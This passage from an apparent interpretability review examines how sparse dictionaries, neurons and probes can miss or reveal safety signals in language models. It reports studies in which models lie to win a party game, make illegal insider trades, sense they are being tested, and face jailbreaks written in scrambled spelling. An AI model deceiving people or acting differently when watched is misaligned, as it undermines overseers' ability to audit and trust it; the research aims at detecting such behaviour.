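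These scores differ because small contributions from error nodes compound over the steps of a path. If error nodes supply a fifth of the input at every step, only 64% of the influence on a two-step path is traceable to the prompt, and 41% on a four-step path. The reconstruction error for this 18-layer model was only about 11.5%, so the size of an error is a poor predictor of its share of the influence. The largest dictionary trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

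Most of the published case studies worked despite the error nodes, but one that failed is relevant to safety. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing malware, which the researchers had written with scrambled spelling and capitals to get past its safeguards. On the scrambled words, almost every node in the graph was an error node, so the researchers could not trace how the model had identified the request as harmful. They suggest this happened because the text was too unlike the dictionary's training data. People who try to get around safeguards often write strange text on purpose, so a dictionary may be least informative about those conversations. The graph did still show the decision to refuse, because the features for refusing were active and readable afterwards.

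A graph with few error nodes can also be incomplete. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but did not show how the model identified B as correct. It left out the important step, how the model determined where to attend, because the method takes attention patterns as given. The replacement score does not measure this kind of gap.

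### How much of the error comes from the dictionary

The error e is the difference between x and x̂, so it can contain the dictionary's own mistakes as well as things in the model that the dictionary missed. If a latent fires when it shouldn't, it adds a component w to x̂ that was never in x, and e must contain −w to cancel it. A researcher who studied −w would be studying the dictionary's mistake. The journal version by Engels and colleagues proposes the category "introduced error" for this, and suggests that the nonlinear part of the error may be fundamentally different from the rest. They did not measure how much of the total error is introduced.

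Tests against random baselines suggest that the dictionary could account for a large share of the error. The artificial-data experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, described earlier, also had an easier version in which all 3,200 features were equally common. The SAEs had the right number of latents and the right number active. Even so, three of the four designs recovered almost none of the features, though they explained about 67% of the variance. One of them had close matches for only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. All four designs used the same artificial activations, so the failures came from the design and training of the SAEs.

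The same researchers then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, whose true features are unknown. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some part stayed random. In the most successful of these versions, each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAEs. The restricted SAEs also scored similarly to ordinary ones on the other standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well explanations fit the latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for how precisely edits to latents changed the model's answers.

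These latents could still learn a good deal despite the restriction, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to almost any target. The comparison shows that a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the variables the model uses, but it doesn't show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones.

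Separate training runs on the same activations can also produce different dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared dictionaries trained from different random starting points. When computing power was limited, reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving while the similarity between the learned directions was still within 1.5% of a random baseline. Two such dictionaries can have errors of about the same size but with different contents. An auditor could therefore compare the errors of several independently trained dictionaries, since a signal that appears in several of them is more likely to come from the model than a signal that appears in only one.

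### Reading neurons directly

If so much of the difficulty comes from the dictionary, it might be better to do without one. An MLP block contains thousands of units called neurons. Each computes a number h_i and adds h_i times a fixed vector v_i to the residual stream, so the block's whole contribution is

h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_N v_N

Writing an MLP layer's output as a weighted sum over its neurons, plus a bias, looks like an SAE's reconstruction, but it has no error term because the neurons are parts of the model. Most researchers stopped studying neurons because individual ones seemed to respond to unrelated things, which they usually explained by superposition.

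In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the components that make a verb agree with its subject. Earlier comparisons of neurons with SAE latents had used the outputs of MLP blocks, which add together the contributions of all the neurons. Measuring the neurons before that addition made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers also used a better method for estimating each neuron's effect. With both changes, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and the circuits were about as sparse as those built from SAE latents. However, subject-verb agreement is a narrow grammatical task and much easier to isolate than deception.

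*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that a neuron that seems to have unrelated jobs has usually grown outwards from one job. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Cammarata helped to produce some of the early evidence for superposition, and he now thinks that he and others misread it. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single job.

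Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts. In a companion study, they found that neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviour.

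An important objection concerns how many neurons one would have to read. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model raised the loss by only 2.9%. The model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and the 92.2% covers only the experts chosen for a token, not a shared expert that is always on. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that under the same rule the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together would bring this down to 12%.

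inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and found that the number of neurons needed per token rises with model size. For the same 2.9% rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. The largest has 62 layers, so it needs roughly 4,600 neurons per layer, compared with tens or hundreds of active latents in a typical SAE. The increase was much smaller in some other families, such as 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite. Thousands of active units per layer would make it hard to notice the few that matter, even for AI agents, which could read far more descriptions than people can.

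Cutting the weakest 92.2% of activations from the analysis leaves out part of the model's computation, much as ignoring e does. The resulting 2.9% rise in average loss is no better evidence about deception than the loss tests on SAEs were. If thousands of neurons each weakly supported a standing variable, their activations could all fall below the cut on every token. Unlike e, however, the omitted part consists of known units, which a researcher can restore one at a time.

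Researchers also disagree about whether the neurons are as readable as these studies suggest. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder features with neurons, ignoring the neurons' weaker activations, and found the features substantially better on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata would probably reply that the older tools and designs explain much of these results. Part of the disagreement may also come from definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) points out that firing on similar inputs, having a short description and playing one causal role are separate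 criteria, so a unit can meet one and fail another. For example, the John neuron has one role if judged by its output but two if judged by its inputs.

Being able to read a model's neurons does not make its residual stream readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Her reasons include that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons write into a residual stream of only 4,096 dimensions. Attention layers write into it too, and reading neurons does not explain what they contribute. If a model inferred early in a conversation that it was being tested, an auditor might see from the neurons how it reached that conclusion.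 But attention could carry the conclusion to later tokens, where the auditor would still have to find it in the residual stream.

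## What dense latents have been found to do

Dense latents, the other part of what sparse dictionaries leave unexplained, are easier to study than the reconstruction error because each has a direction and a known strength on every token. What they represent still has to be worked out. Sun and colleagues tried to do this for one small model, Gemma 2 2B, and succeeded for less than half of its dense latents.

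Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) had released SAEs for every layer of this model in *Gemma Scope*. Sun and colleagues applied their 10% density threshold to the residual-stream dictionaries with about 16,000 latents at all 26 layers (numbered 0 to 25). These dictionaries are for the base version of the model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. For some experiments, Sun and colleagues also trained their own TopK SAEs on a billion tokens of web text.

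### Pairs of opposite latents

Most of the dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, because an SAE's latents cannot have negative strengths and it therefore takes two of them to represent a quantity that goes both up and down. Suppose the model keeps some quantity along a direction u, and its value relative to the bias is +3 on one token and −2 on the next. The latent with direction u fires at strength 3 on the first token and doesn't fire on the second. The latent with direction −u fires only on the second token, at strength 2. Together they add 3u to the reconstruction on the first token and −2u on the second. If the quantity is positive half the time, each latent fires on about 50% of tokens, even though the quantity is present on all of them.

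To measure this, the researchers compared each latent with every other one. They multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions, and used the highest product as each latent's score. Two latents with exactly opposite encoder and decoder directions score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers found none. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in the TopK SAEs.

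In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) solved the case of a single quantity exactly. With a small sparsity penalty, the best SAE uses one latent if the quantity sits at its minimum more than half the time, and two opposite latents otherwise. It never needs a third, even if some values form a separate cluster far from the rest. With two latents, the best bias is the median, so neither latent has to fire on more than half of the tokens. This fits the 10% to 50% range that Sun and colleagues give for dense latents. Dorrell adds that the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow latents to have negative strengths.

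An auditor therefore has to read the two latents together, as one signed number. Their labels won't necessarily be opposites, such as "honest" and "dishonest". *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs in which a single latent can be positive or negative. In a blinded check, a judge could rarely name opposite meanings for a latent's positive and negative sides, although interventions on the two sides had opposite effects.

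### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun and colleagues then tested whether dense latents come from the activations or from the way SAEs learn. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from every activation at layer 25, the last layer, and trained a new SAE on the rest. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. The SAE trained without the dense subspace formed far fewer dense latents than the original or the control, at dictionary sizes of both 16,384 and 32,768. The number of dense latents leveled off within about 100,000 training steps, and longer training didn't remove them.

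If SAE training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have formed a fresh set. It did not, so something in the activations must be responsible for them. The experiment does not show that the model uses whatever is responsible, and it covers only the last layer, which has unusually many dense latents.

To remove dense latents, Google DeepMind's *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025) added a training penalty on latents that fire too often. A reader objected that these latents might be the basis directions of a dense subspace, in which case the penalty could split them into sparser latents that score better on interpretability but are further from the model's own features. The retraining experiment supports this objection, at least for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. An auditor who chose a dictionary for its lack of dense latents might therefore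 be choosing one that describes the dense subspace badly.

### Position, grammar and output

The researchers sorted the dense latents into six classes, using an automatic test with a chosen cutoff for each.

Position latents track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole input. The researchers took 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, projected each activation onto a latent's direction, and correlated the result with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the beginning of the input. They counted a latent as a position latent if any of these rank correlations exceeded 0.4 in absolute value. Sentence and paragraph latents occur mostly before layer 10, while latents for position in the whole input occur throughout the model. The paragraph latents did not respond to artificially inserted line breaks, so they seem to follow the real divisions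 of the text. Position information is useful at every token because, for example, a model can hardly predict a full stop without tracking how long the sentence has run.

Another class, mostly in the early layers, fires on words that carry much of a sentence's meaning. The researchers took 10,000 sentences from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English with a grammatical tag on every word, and tested how well the tags predicted whether each latent fired. Narrow categories such as verbs predicted poorly, so the researchers merged nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into a group of "meaningful words". For many latents this group scored about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers chose the group after seeing the results for narrower categories, so the score is weaker evidence than it would be if they had predicted the group in advance.

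At the last layer, some dense latents raise or lower the probability of every next token that starts with a particular letter. The researchers listed the 100 tokens that each latent promotes most and the 100 it suppresses most, and kept the latent if at least 90% of either list began with the same character. At layer 25, 114 latents passed, of which 21 were dense, about a fifth of the dense latents in that layer. The one for R fires on 16% of tokens, while latents for longer beginnings, such as "br", fire on around 0.6%. This test uses only the latents' weights, so it shows which tokens they directly promote or suppress but not how much the model's output depends on them.

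The class with the least obvious function helps set how confident the model's predictions are. The model rescales its final activation to a standard length, then multiplies it by a matrix to give every possible next token a score. Some directions hardly affect the scores in the multiplication, but a substantial part of the activation's length lies along them, so they lower the scores through the rescaling. If the part that the matrix turns into scores has length 3 and the rest has length 4, the whole activation has length 5, and rescaling leaves the scores at 3/5 of what they would be without the rest. Smaller scores flatten the probabilities, which raises their entropy, the standard measure of how uncertain a prediction is.

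Sun and colleagues looked for latents whose encoder directions lie partly in the ten directions that affect the scores least. Only 0.4% of the latents at layer 25 passed their cutoff, but three-quarters of those were dense, and they made up 40% of all the dense latents there. The researchers then removed the information along some of these latents' directions and compared the change in entropy with the change from removing 50 random latents. One latent had a particularly large effect. Removing it and its opposite partner lowered the entropy, and the drop shrank considerably when the researchers held the rescaling fixed, as expected under this mechanism. The pair's strength also correlates closely with the entropy of the model's predictions. But other latents in the class had almost no effect on entropy, so this mechanism doesn't explain the whole 40%.

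The last of these classes is a pair of opposite latents that reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cutoff was a cosine similarity of 0.75. The pair appeared in dictionaries of different widths and sparsities. Sun and colleagues had expected more dense latents to reconstruct the leading components, since those components hold so much of the variance, but the other dense latents were only weakly related to even the top five. Latents of this kind are at best partly explained, because their direction is known but their meaning is not.

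### Latents that bind to the context

The remaining class matters most for an audit. In the middle layers, some dense latents fire on long, unbroken stretches of text whose subject changes from one document to the next. In one passage, a latent at layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while its opposite partner fired on text about looking for a buyer. In another passage, the same latent fired on text about healthcare and its partner on text about a press conference.

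The researchers had a language model explain the layer-12 latent from five examples at a time. When the examples came from the same document, the explanations were specific: trauma in children, a series of novels, the band Greta Van Fleet. When they came from different documents, the explanations were vague, along the lines of "a particular thing that the text refers to by name". Labelling pipelines normally draw examples from all over a corpus, so they would produce vague labels for a latent like this.

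To test whether the model uses these latents, Sun and colleagues gave it passages of at least 400 tokens and recorded the phrases on which each latent in a pair fired. The model then continued each passage three times, once without steering and once steered towards each latent, at twice the strength that latent had reached earlier in the passage. Another language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled more. When steering changed the verdict, it did so in the intended direction 76.5% of the time for one pair at layer 12 and 81.5% for one at layer 13. Steering that merely scrambled the text should have given about 50%. The judge was undecided in only 2–5% of cases, compared with 53–80% when given phrases from other passages.

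The researchers suggest that each pair acts as a register, a storage slot whose contents depend on the passage, and marks which of the current topics is active. They could not rule out that the latents instead stand for some fixed property too abstract to name. Either way, a dense latent can influence what the model writes about, and readers can't tell how from a label based on other documents.

Such a pair could matter for safety if, in a transcript of an AI agent at work, it marked whether the current step serves the user's request or some other aim. The latents would have that meaning only within that transcript, and their label might be something like "specific named concepts". Nobody has found such a case, though apparently no one has looked for one in these latents.

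### What remains unexplained

The kinds of dense latent change with depth. Early layers have dense latents for grammar and for position within sentences and paragraphs, middle layers have context-binding latents, and the last layers have latents for letters and entropy. The share of latents that are dense is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. The subspaces that the densest latents span overlap heavily within layers 0 to 4 and again within layers 10 to 22, then change sharply near the output. A dense subspace that persists through half the model is what one would expect if the model were carrying some lasting state forward, but the overlap does not show what that state is.

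Unexplained dense latents are probably more common in these middle layers than the overall figure suggests. At layer 25, the last layer, the letter and entropy classes make up about 60% of the dense latents if they barely overlap. Less than half of the dense latents across all layers have been classified, so the share across the other layers must be lower still. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the unexplained latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features with no meaning of their own.

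Most of the dense latents whose function has been identified do routine work that any language model needs on nearly every token. This gives some reason to worry less that dense latents hide intentions. Routine work is now the first explanation to try for a dense latent that can't be interpreted, which might have seemed suspicious in itself before the study.

The reduction is smaller than the list of classes might suggest, though, because the study did not test for deception, goals or evaluation awareness. It tested for properties that are easy to label automatically, such as punctuation, first letters and grammatical tags, so it is not surprising that the simple explanations it found were of these kinds. A small base model would also be unlikely to have latents for deception, goals or evaluation awareness, since it has had no assistant training that could give it a lasting goal, and little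 in its training would lead it to represent whether someone is testing it.

A latent in one of these classes could also have a second role. At the cutoff for position latents, a rank correlation of 0.4, position accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the ranks. Many position latents may fit much better than that, but one near the cutoff could carry a good deal of other information in how strongly it fires. So could a latent that grammatical tags predict with a score of 0.75.

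### One strong direction, endlessly many codes

Another problem with reading dense latents one at a time is that the choice of latents can be partly arbitrary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, shows this for an extreme case, a single very strong direction. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few token positions, and these values draw attention towards those tokens. As a result, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models tested lies along the first principal component.

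The paper proves that when activations vary along only one direction, infinitely many TopK dictionaries reconstruct them perfectly. This holds if the activation space has at least three dimensions and the dictionary has at least four latents and allows at least two to be active at once. In some pairs of these dictionaries, every active latent in one is nearly perpendicular to every active latent in the other.

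Suppose, for example, that the signal has strength 3 along a direction v. One latent with direction v and strength 3 reconstructs it, and so do two latents of strength 3 each that lean 60° away from v on opposite sides. Each of the two contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 along v, and their sideways parts, of length 2.6, cancel. With suitable strengths, the pair could lean in any other sideways direction, or at any other angle below 90°, and still reconstruct the signal. TopK limits the number of active latents but does not penalize their strengths, so it does not favor the single aligned latent.

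Trained dictionaries behave much as the proof suggests. Each model had between 38 and 106 latents that partly aligned with the strong direction and together reconstructed it, and almost none recurred when the researchers trained another SAE from a different random start. These latents can also look very important because removing them can do a lot of damage. In the example, removing one of the two leaning latents leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which pushes the activation in a direction the original signal never had. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. For the top 50 latents in four models, removing only the sideways parts caused 88–100% of the damage that removing the whole latents did.

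An auditor who ranked latents by their effect on such a model could therefore spend all their time labelling latents that arose by chance in one training run. Reading the strong component directly avoids this problem, because the component is well defined. The researchers similarly handled it separately, removing it before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred between runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing dictionary, leaving the partly aligned latents out of the ranking worked about as well.

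The strong direction also inflates reconstruction scores. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. On the tokens with the enormous values, about 63 of the 64 active latents in ordinary SAEs for three of the models were at least slightly aligned with the direction. This leaves almost no room to describe anything else in the model's activations at those positions.

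These results barely weaken the taxonomy by Sun and colleagues, because Gemma 2 2B is one of the least affected models. Its strongest direction accounts for 78% of the variance, and 87% of its top 50 latents recurred between runs. The partly aligned latents also aren't necessarily dense, since in Llama 3.1 8B they fire almost only on the first token.

A milder form of the ambiguity probably affects dense latents in Gemma. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that the subspace of dense latents is similar across random seeds, but the individual latents differ. Suppose two quantities, a and b, are present on every token along perpendicular directions. A dictionary can give each its own direction or use the two diagonals between them, and either way it needs two active latents per token. If the quantities were sparse, the diagonals would waste a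 latent whenever only one was present, but this rarely happens with dense quantities. If a were the belief that someone is testing the model and b the formality of the text, the activation of a latent on a diagonal would rise with both, and the examples that activate it might not suggest either one. It is therefore safer to search the whole dense subspace for any direction that tracks the variable of interest.

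### Larger and chat-trained models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the taxonomy on a larger or chat-trained model. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) released dictionaries that could be used for this, covering three chat-trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They showed that steering with selected latents could make the models refuse requests, a behaviour that base models are not specifically trained in.

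A repeat would also need to measure density on conversations, since the same latent can be sparse on one kind of text and dense on another. When Dorrell applied a GPT-2 dictionary trained on web pages to the French Wikipedia, a normally sparse latent for French loan words fired widely. A latent for tests or examinations could also become dense if an auditor measured it on hundreds of artificial test scenarios. A list of dense latents compiled from web text could miss one that fires throughout an assistant's replies.

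## Whether probes find safety signals that dictionaries lose

Researchers train probes on examples labelled for a property of interest, such as deception or testing, so probes are better suited to checking whether the reconstruction error or the dense latents carry information about it. Measurements on ordinary text cannot show this. Researchers usually train one probe on the raw activations x and another on the SAE's latents z, using the same examples and labels. If the probe on x does better on new examples, the dictionary may have lost something important, but several less interesting causes can produce the same gap.

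### Probing the two parts separately

A linear probe scores each activation as v·x, where v is a vector of learned weights. Because x = x̂ + e, the score splits exactly in two:

v·x = v·x̂ + v·e

A researcher with a probe that works on raw activations could therefore measure how much of the score difference between honest and deceptive transcripts comes from the reconstruction x̂ and how much from the error e. The decisive test is to train new probes on x̂ alone and on e alone. If only the probe on e works on new transcripts, the signal is in the error.

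The test needs both probes because a probe on the error e can succeed even when a latent tracks the variable perfectly. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for "this is a test" that always fires at 90% of the correct strength. The missing 10% goes into e, where a probe could find it if nothing larger lay in the same direction.

Most studies instead compare x with a handful of latents, which is less informative. Since x̂ = Wz + b, a linear probe on x̂ can draw on every latent at once, while a probe on a few latents misses any signal that is spread more widely. Suppose 100 latents each separate honest from deceptive transcripts by 0.3 standard deviations, with independent noise. One of them ranks a random deceptive transcript above a random honest one 58% of the time, 16 of them together do so 80% of the time, and all 100 do so 98% of the time. A probe on 16 latents would look poor although the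 dictionary had lost nothing. (This ranking probability is the AUROC, the score that most probe studies report. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

### Harmful requests to Gemma

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the reconstruction half of this test in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes at layer 20 of the chat-trained Gemma 2 9B to recognise harmful requests. Some of the requests were wrapped in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The data also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains. The hardest test used prompts from other sources, two jailbreaks absent from the probes' training data, and new kinds of harmless request, such as asking for a dangerous instruction to be repeated in capitals.

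The raw probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on the reconstruction alone scored less than 0.003 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the raw probe ranked about one pair in 1,000 wrongly, and the reconstruction probe about one in 20. After the researchers fine-tuned the SAE on chat data, the gap was still 0.039.

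The researchers concluded that the reconstruction discards relevant information, which is probably right. Another possible explanation is that several cues fitted the training prompts equally well and the probe on x̂ learned one that didn't carry over to new jailbreaks. A probe trained on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts could tell these explanations apart. If it still did worse than a probe trained on the raw activations for the same prompts, the reconstruction would have lost relevant information. They did not report that experiment, or a probe on the reconstruction error.

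No probe on a single latent could fit even the training set. With five or more latents the gap mostly closed, and about 20 were enough to fit the familiar prompts almost perfectly, so much of the single-latent failure came from the signal being spread over several latents. But these probes also did worse than the raw probe on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected them to do better, because they thought a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental cues.

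Rarity in the SAE's training text does not seem to be the whole explanation either. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the latent probes and the raw probe. Adding the probes' own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference, though the results were noisy.

Researchers disagree about how much such a gap counts against dictionaries. In an online discussion of these results, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even a dictionary that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce better probes than raw activations. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that he would have been happy if the dictionary probes had performed only slightly worse. He thought a large gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent was not one of the model's own concepts.

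A reader in the same exchange as Marks gave an example of that last possibility. The model might use a concept that correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. A dictionary could capture the model's concept correctly and still do worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. That would suit an audit better, since an auditor cares about the states a model acts on. However, a mismatch of concepts is a weaker explanation for the reconstruction probe's result, because that probe could combine all the latents in whatever way matched the benchmark.

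Harmful intent is a property of the user's request, and the experiment did not require Gemma to deceive anyone or pursue a goal. The experiment is still the most direct evidence from probes that a dictionary can lose safety-relevant information, although the loss was small.

### What 113 other datasets add

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) broadened the comparison to 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a message is spam or a sentence is grammatical. None of the tasks concerned the model's own honesty or whether someone was testing it. The researchers ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the central ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

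For each task, the researchers picked the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a probe on them. They compared this probe with five standard methods applied to the raw activations at the last token. The latent probes beat the raw ones on only 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each task, adding latent probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score.

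A shortage of training examples could in principle explain such a result, because a latent that fires rarely may be active in only a few of them. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024 and also tried unbalanced classes and wrong labels. Latent probes had no average advantage under any of these conditions. In the DeepMind experiment, the probes had about 4,000 training examples and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the familiar kinds, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain that result. A shortage could matter much more in a real audit, where the auditor may have only a dozen transcripts of the behaviour.

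Some of the gap in the 113 tasks probably comes from restricting the probe to a few latents, since the probes improved as they used more latents. They also improved with dictionaries that had more active latents per token, while the total number of latents hardly mattered. This fits the theoretical argument that a dictionary with too few active latents mixes or omits features. Better reconstruction did not help much. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, probe scores rose slightly, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

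The gap between raw probes and latent probes also depends on how much effort goes into each. A probe on the last token can miss a signal that appears earlier in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the latent probes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, their win rate on 60 of the datasets rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% after the researchers let the raw probes learn how to weight the tokens.

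One failure shows that a latent can be narrower than its label. A latent for mentions of living rooms separated English passages almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. On passages translated into French, its AUROC was only 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. An auditor who searched French transcripts with this latent would miss mentions of living rooms. The missing information could have been in a French latent or in the error, but the main experiments included no probe on the reconstruction or the error to locate it.

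A gap in favour of raw activations may also partly reflect how well they fit the quirks of a dataset. One task was to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people. A latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation scored 0.82, because the ChatGPT passages more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The raw probe had learned the same cue. In another task, the grammar labels were unreliable, and a vote among three language models disagreed with a quarter of them. On those disputed sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than the raw probe did, apparently because the raw probe had learned some of the labellers' mistakes.

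### Lies in a game and trades on a tip

The evidence on deception is weaker. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained linear probes to detect deceptive answers. They also tried probes on SAE latents. Smith and colleagues report that the probes on raw activations did better, but they give no scores and mention no probe on the reconstruction or the error. The result points in the same direction as the harmful-intent study, but it would also fit a signal spread over many latents.

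In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied deception using sparse dictionaries. They gave 38 models the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads one faction and the other players demand to know which side it is on. The prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models lied at least once, although each was tested only 2 to 30 times.

The researchers then searched the labels of a Gemma 2 dictionary for words such as "deception" and "falsehood", and checked whether the matching latents fired during the lies. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most cases. Only a latent for secrecy fired reliably, but the game is full of secret roles, so this latent might fire just as much before an honest answer. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers tried steering with more than 100 latents related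 to deception and similar topics. Turning these down did not make the model honest.

The second experiment seemed to show the opposite. The researchers wrote 149 prompts about a simulated stock trader with inside information and sorted Llama 70B's answers by whether it made the illegal trade. Without using the latents' labels, they ranked about 65,000 latents by how much their average strength differed between the trades and the refusals. The two groups looked clearly separate in heat maps and in a two-dimensional plot of the latents. The researchers concluded that unlabelled latents carry a signal that the labels miss.

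The insider-trading result is weak evidence for a deception signal because the groups differ in whether the model traded, not whether it lied. The latents that separated them best had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Quantity fields in structured data", which describe the topic and format of the text. Since the researchers built the prompts from different combinations of phrases, the latents may have reflected which phrases were more likely to lead to a trade. The latents of a smaller model, Llama 8B, also separated the groups, even though the 70B model had written the answers. This suggests that the separation came from differences in the text, since Llama 8B could hardly contain the state behind the 70B model's decision.

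The selected latents were also not tested on new prompts. Even if none of the 65,000 latents were related to the answers, about 65 would show a difference that occurs by chance only once in 1,000 tries. Plotting the largest differences on the same prompts used to select them will therefore nearly always produce a striking picture.

The party game does show that a keyword search for "deception" can find nothing while a model is lying. The most likely reason is that the label is wrong, or at least that people read it too broadly. A latent labelled as deception and betrayal may activate on stories about betrayal, much as the "biding time" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet seems to activate on lines about patience and revenge. Kantamneni and colleagues found a clear case of mislabelling in their own tasks. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names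 of researchers and scientific authors", so a search for "Italy" would have missed it.

Nothing in *The Secret Agenda* shows that the signal was missing from the dictionary. DeLeeuw and colleagues did not train a probe on the raw activations x, so they did not establish that there was a readable signal to lose. They also did not probe the reconstruction x̂ or the error e. A follow-up could collect many honest and dishonest answers from the same position in the game and train probes on x, x̂ and e with half of them. If the probe on x̂ worked on the other half, the dictionary would have kept the signal and the problem would be in the labels. If only the probes on x and e worked, the dictionary would have lost the signal.

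### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is easier to label, since researchers know which prompts come from tests. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied it in Llama 3.3 70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They built each probe from the difference between the model's average activations in testing and deployment contexts. On a set of questions about testing and deployment, the probe they relied on most scored 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, so the probe detected more than these simple cues.

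This probe classified as test-like all the prompts in an existing deception test about insider trading, 94% of those in a test of deliberate underperformance, but only 37% of those in a different deception test. The researchers suspected that the prompts in that last test were more realistic. They also noticed that test-like prompts tended to have more formatting, and that the probe reacted to ordinary users' maths questions that looked like benchmark problems.

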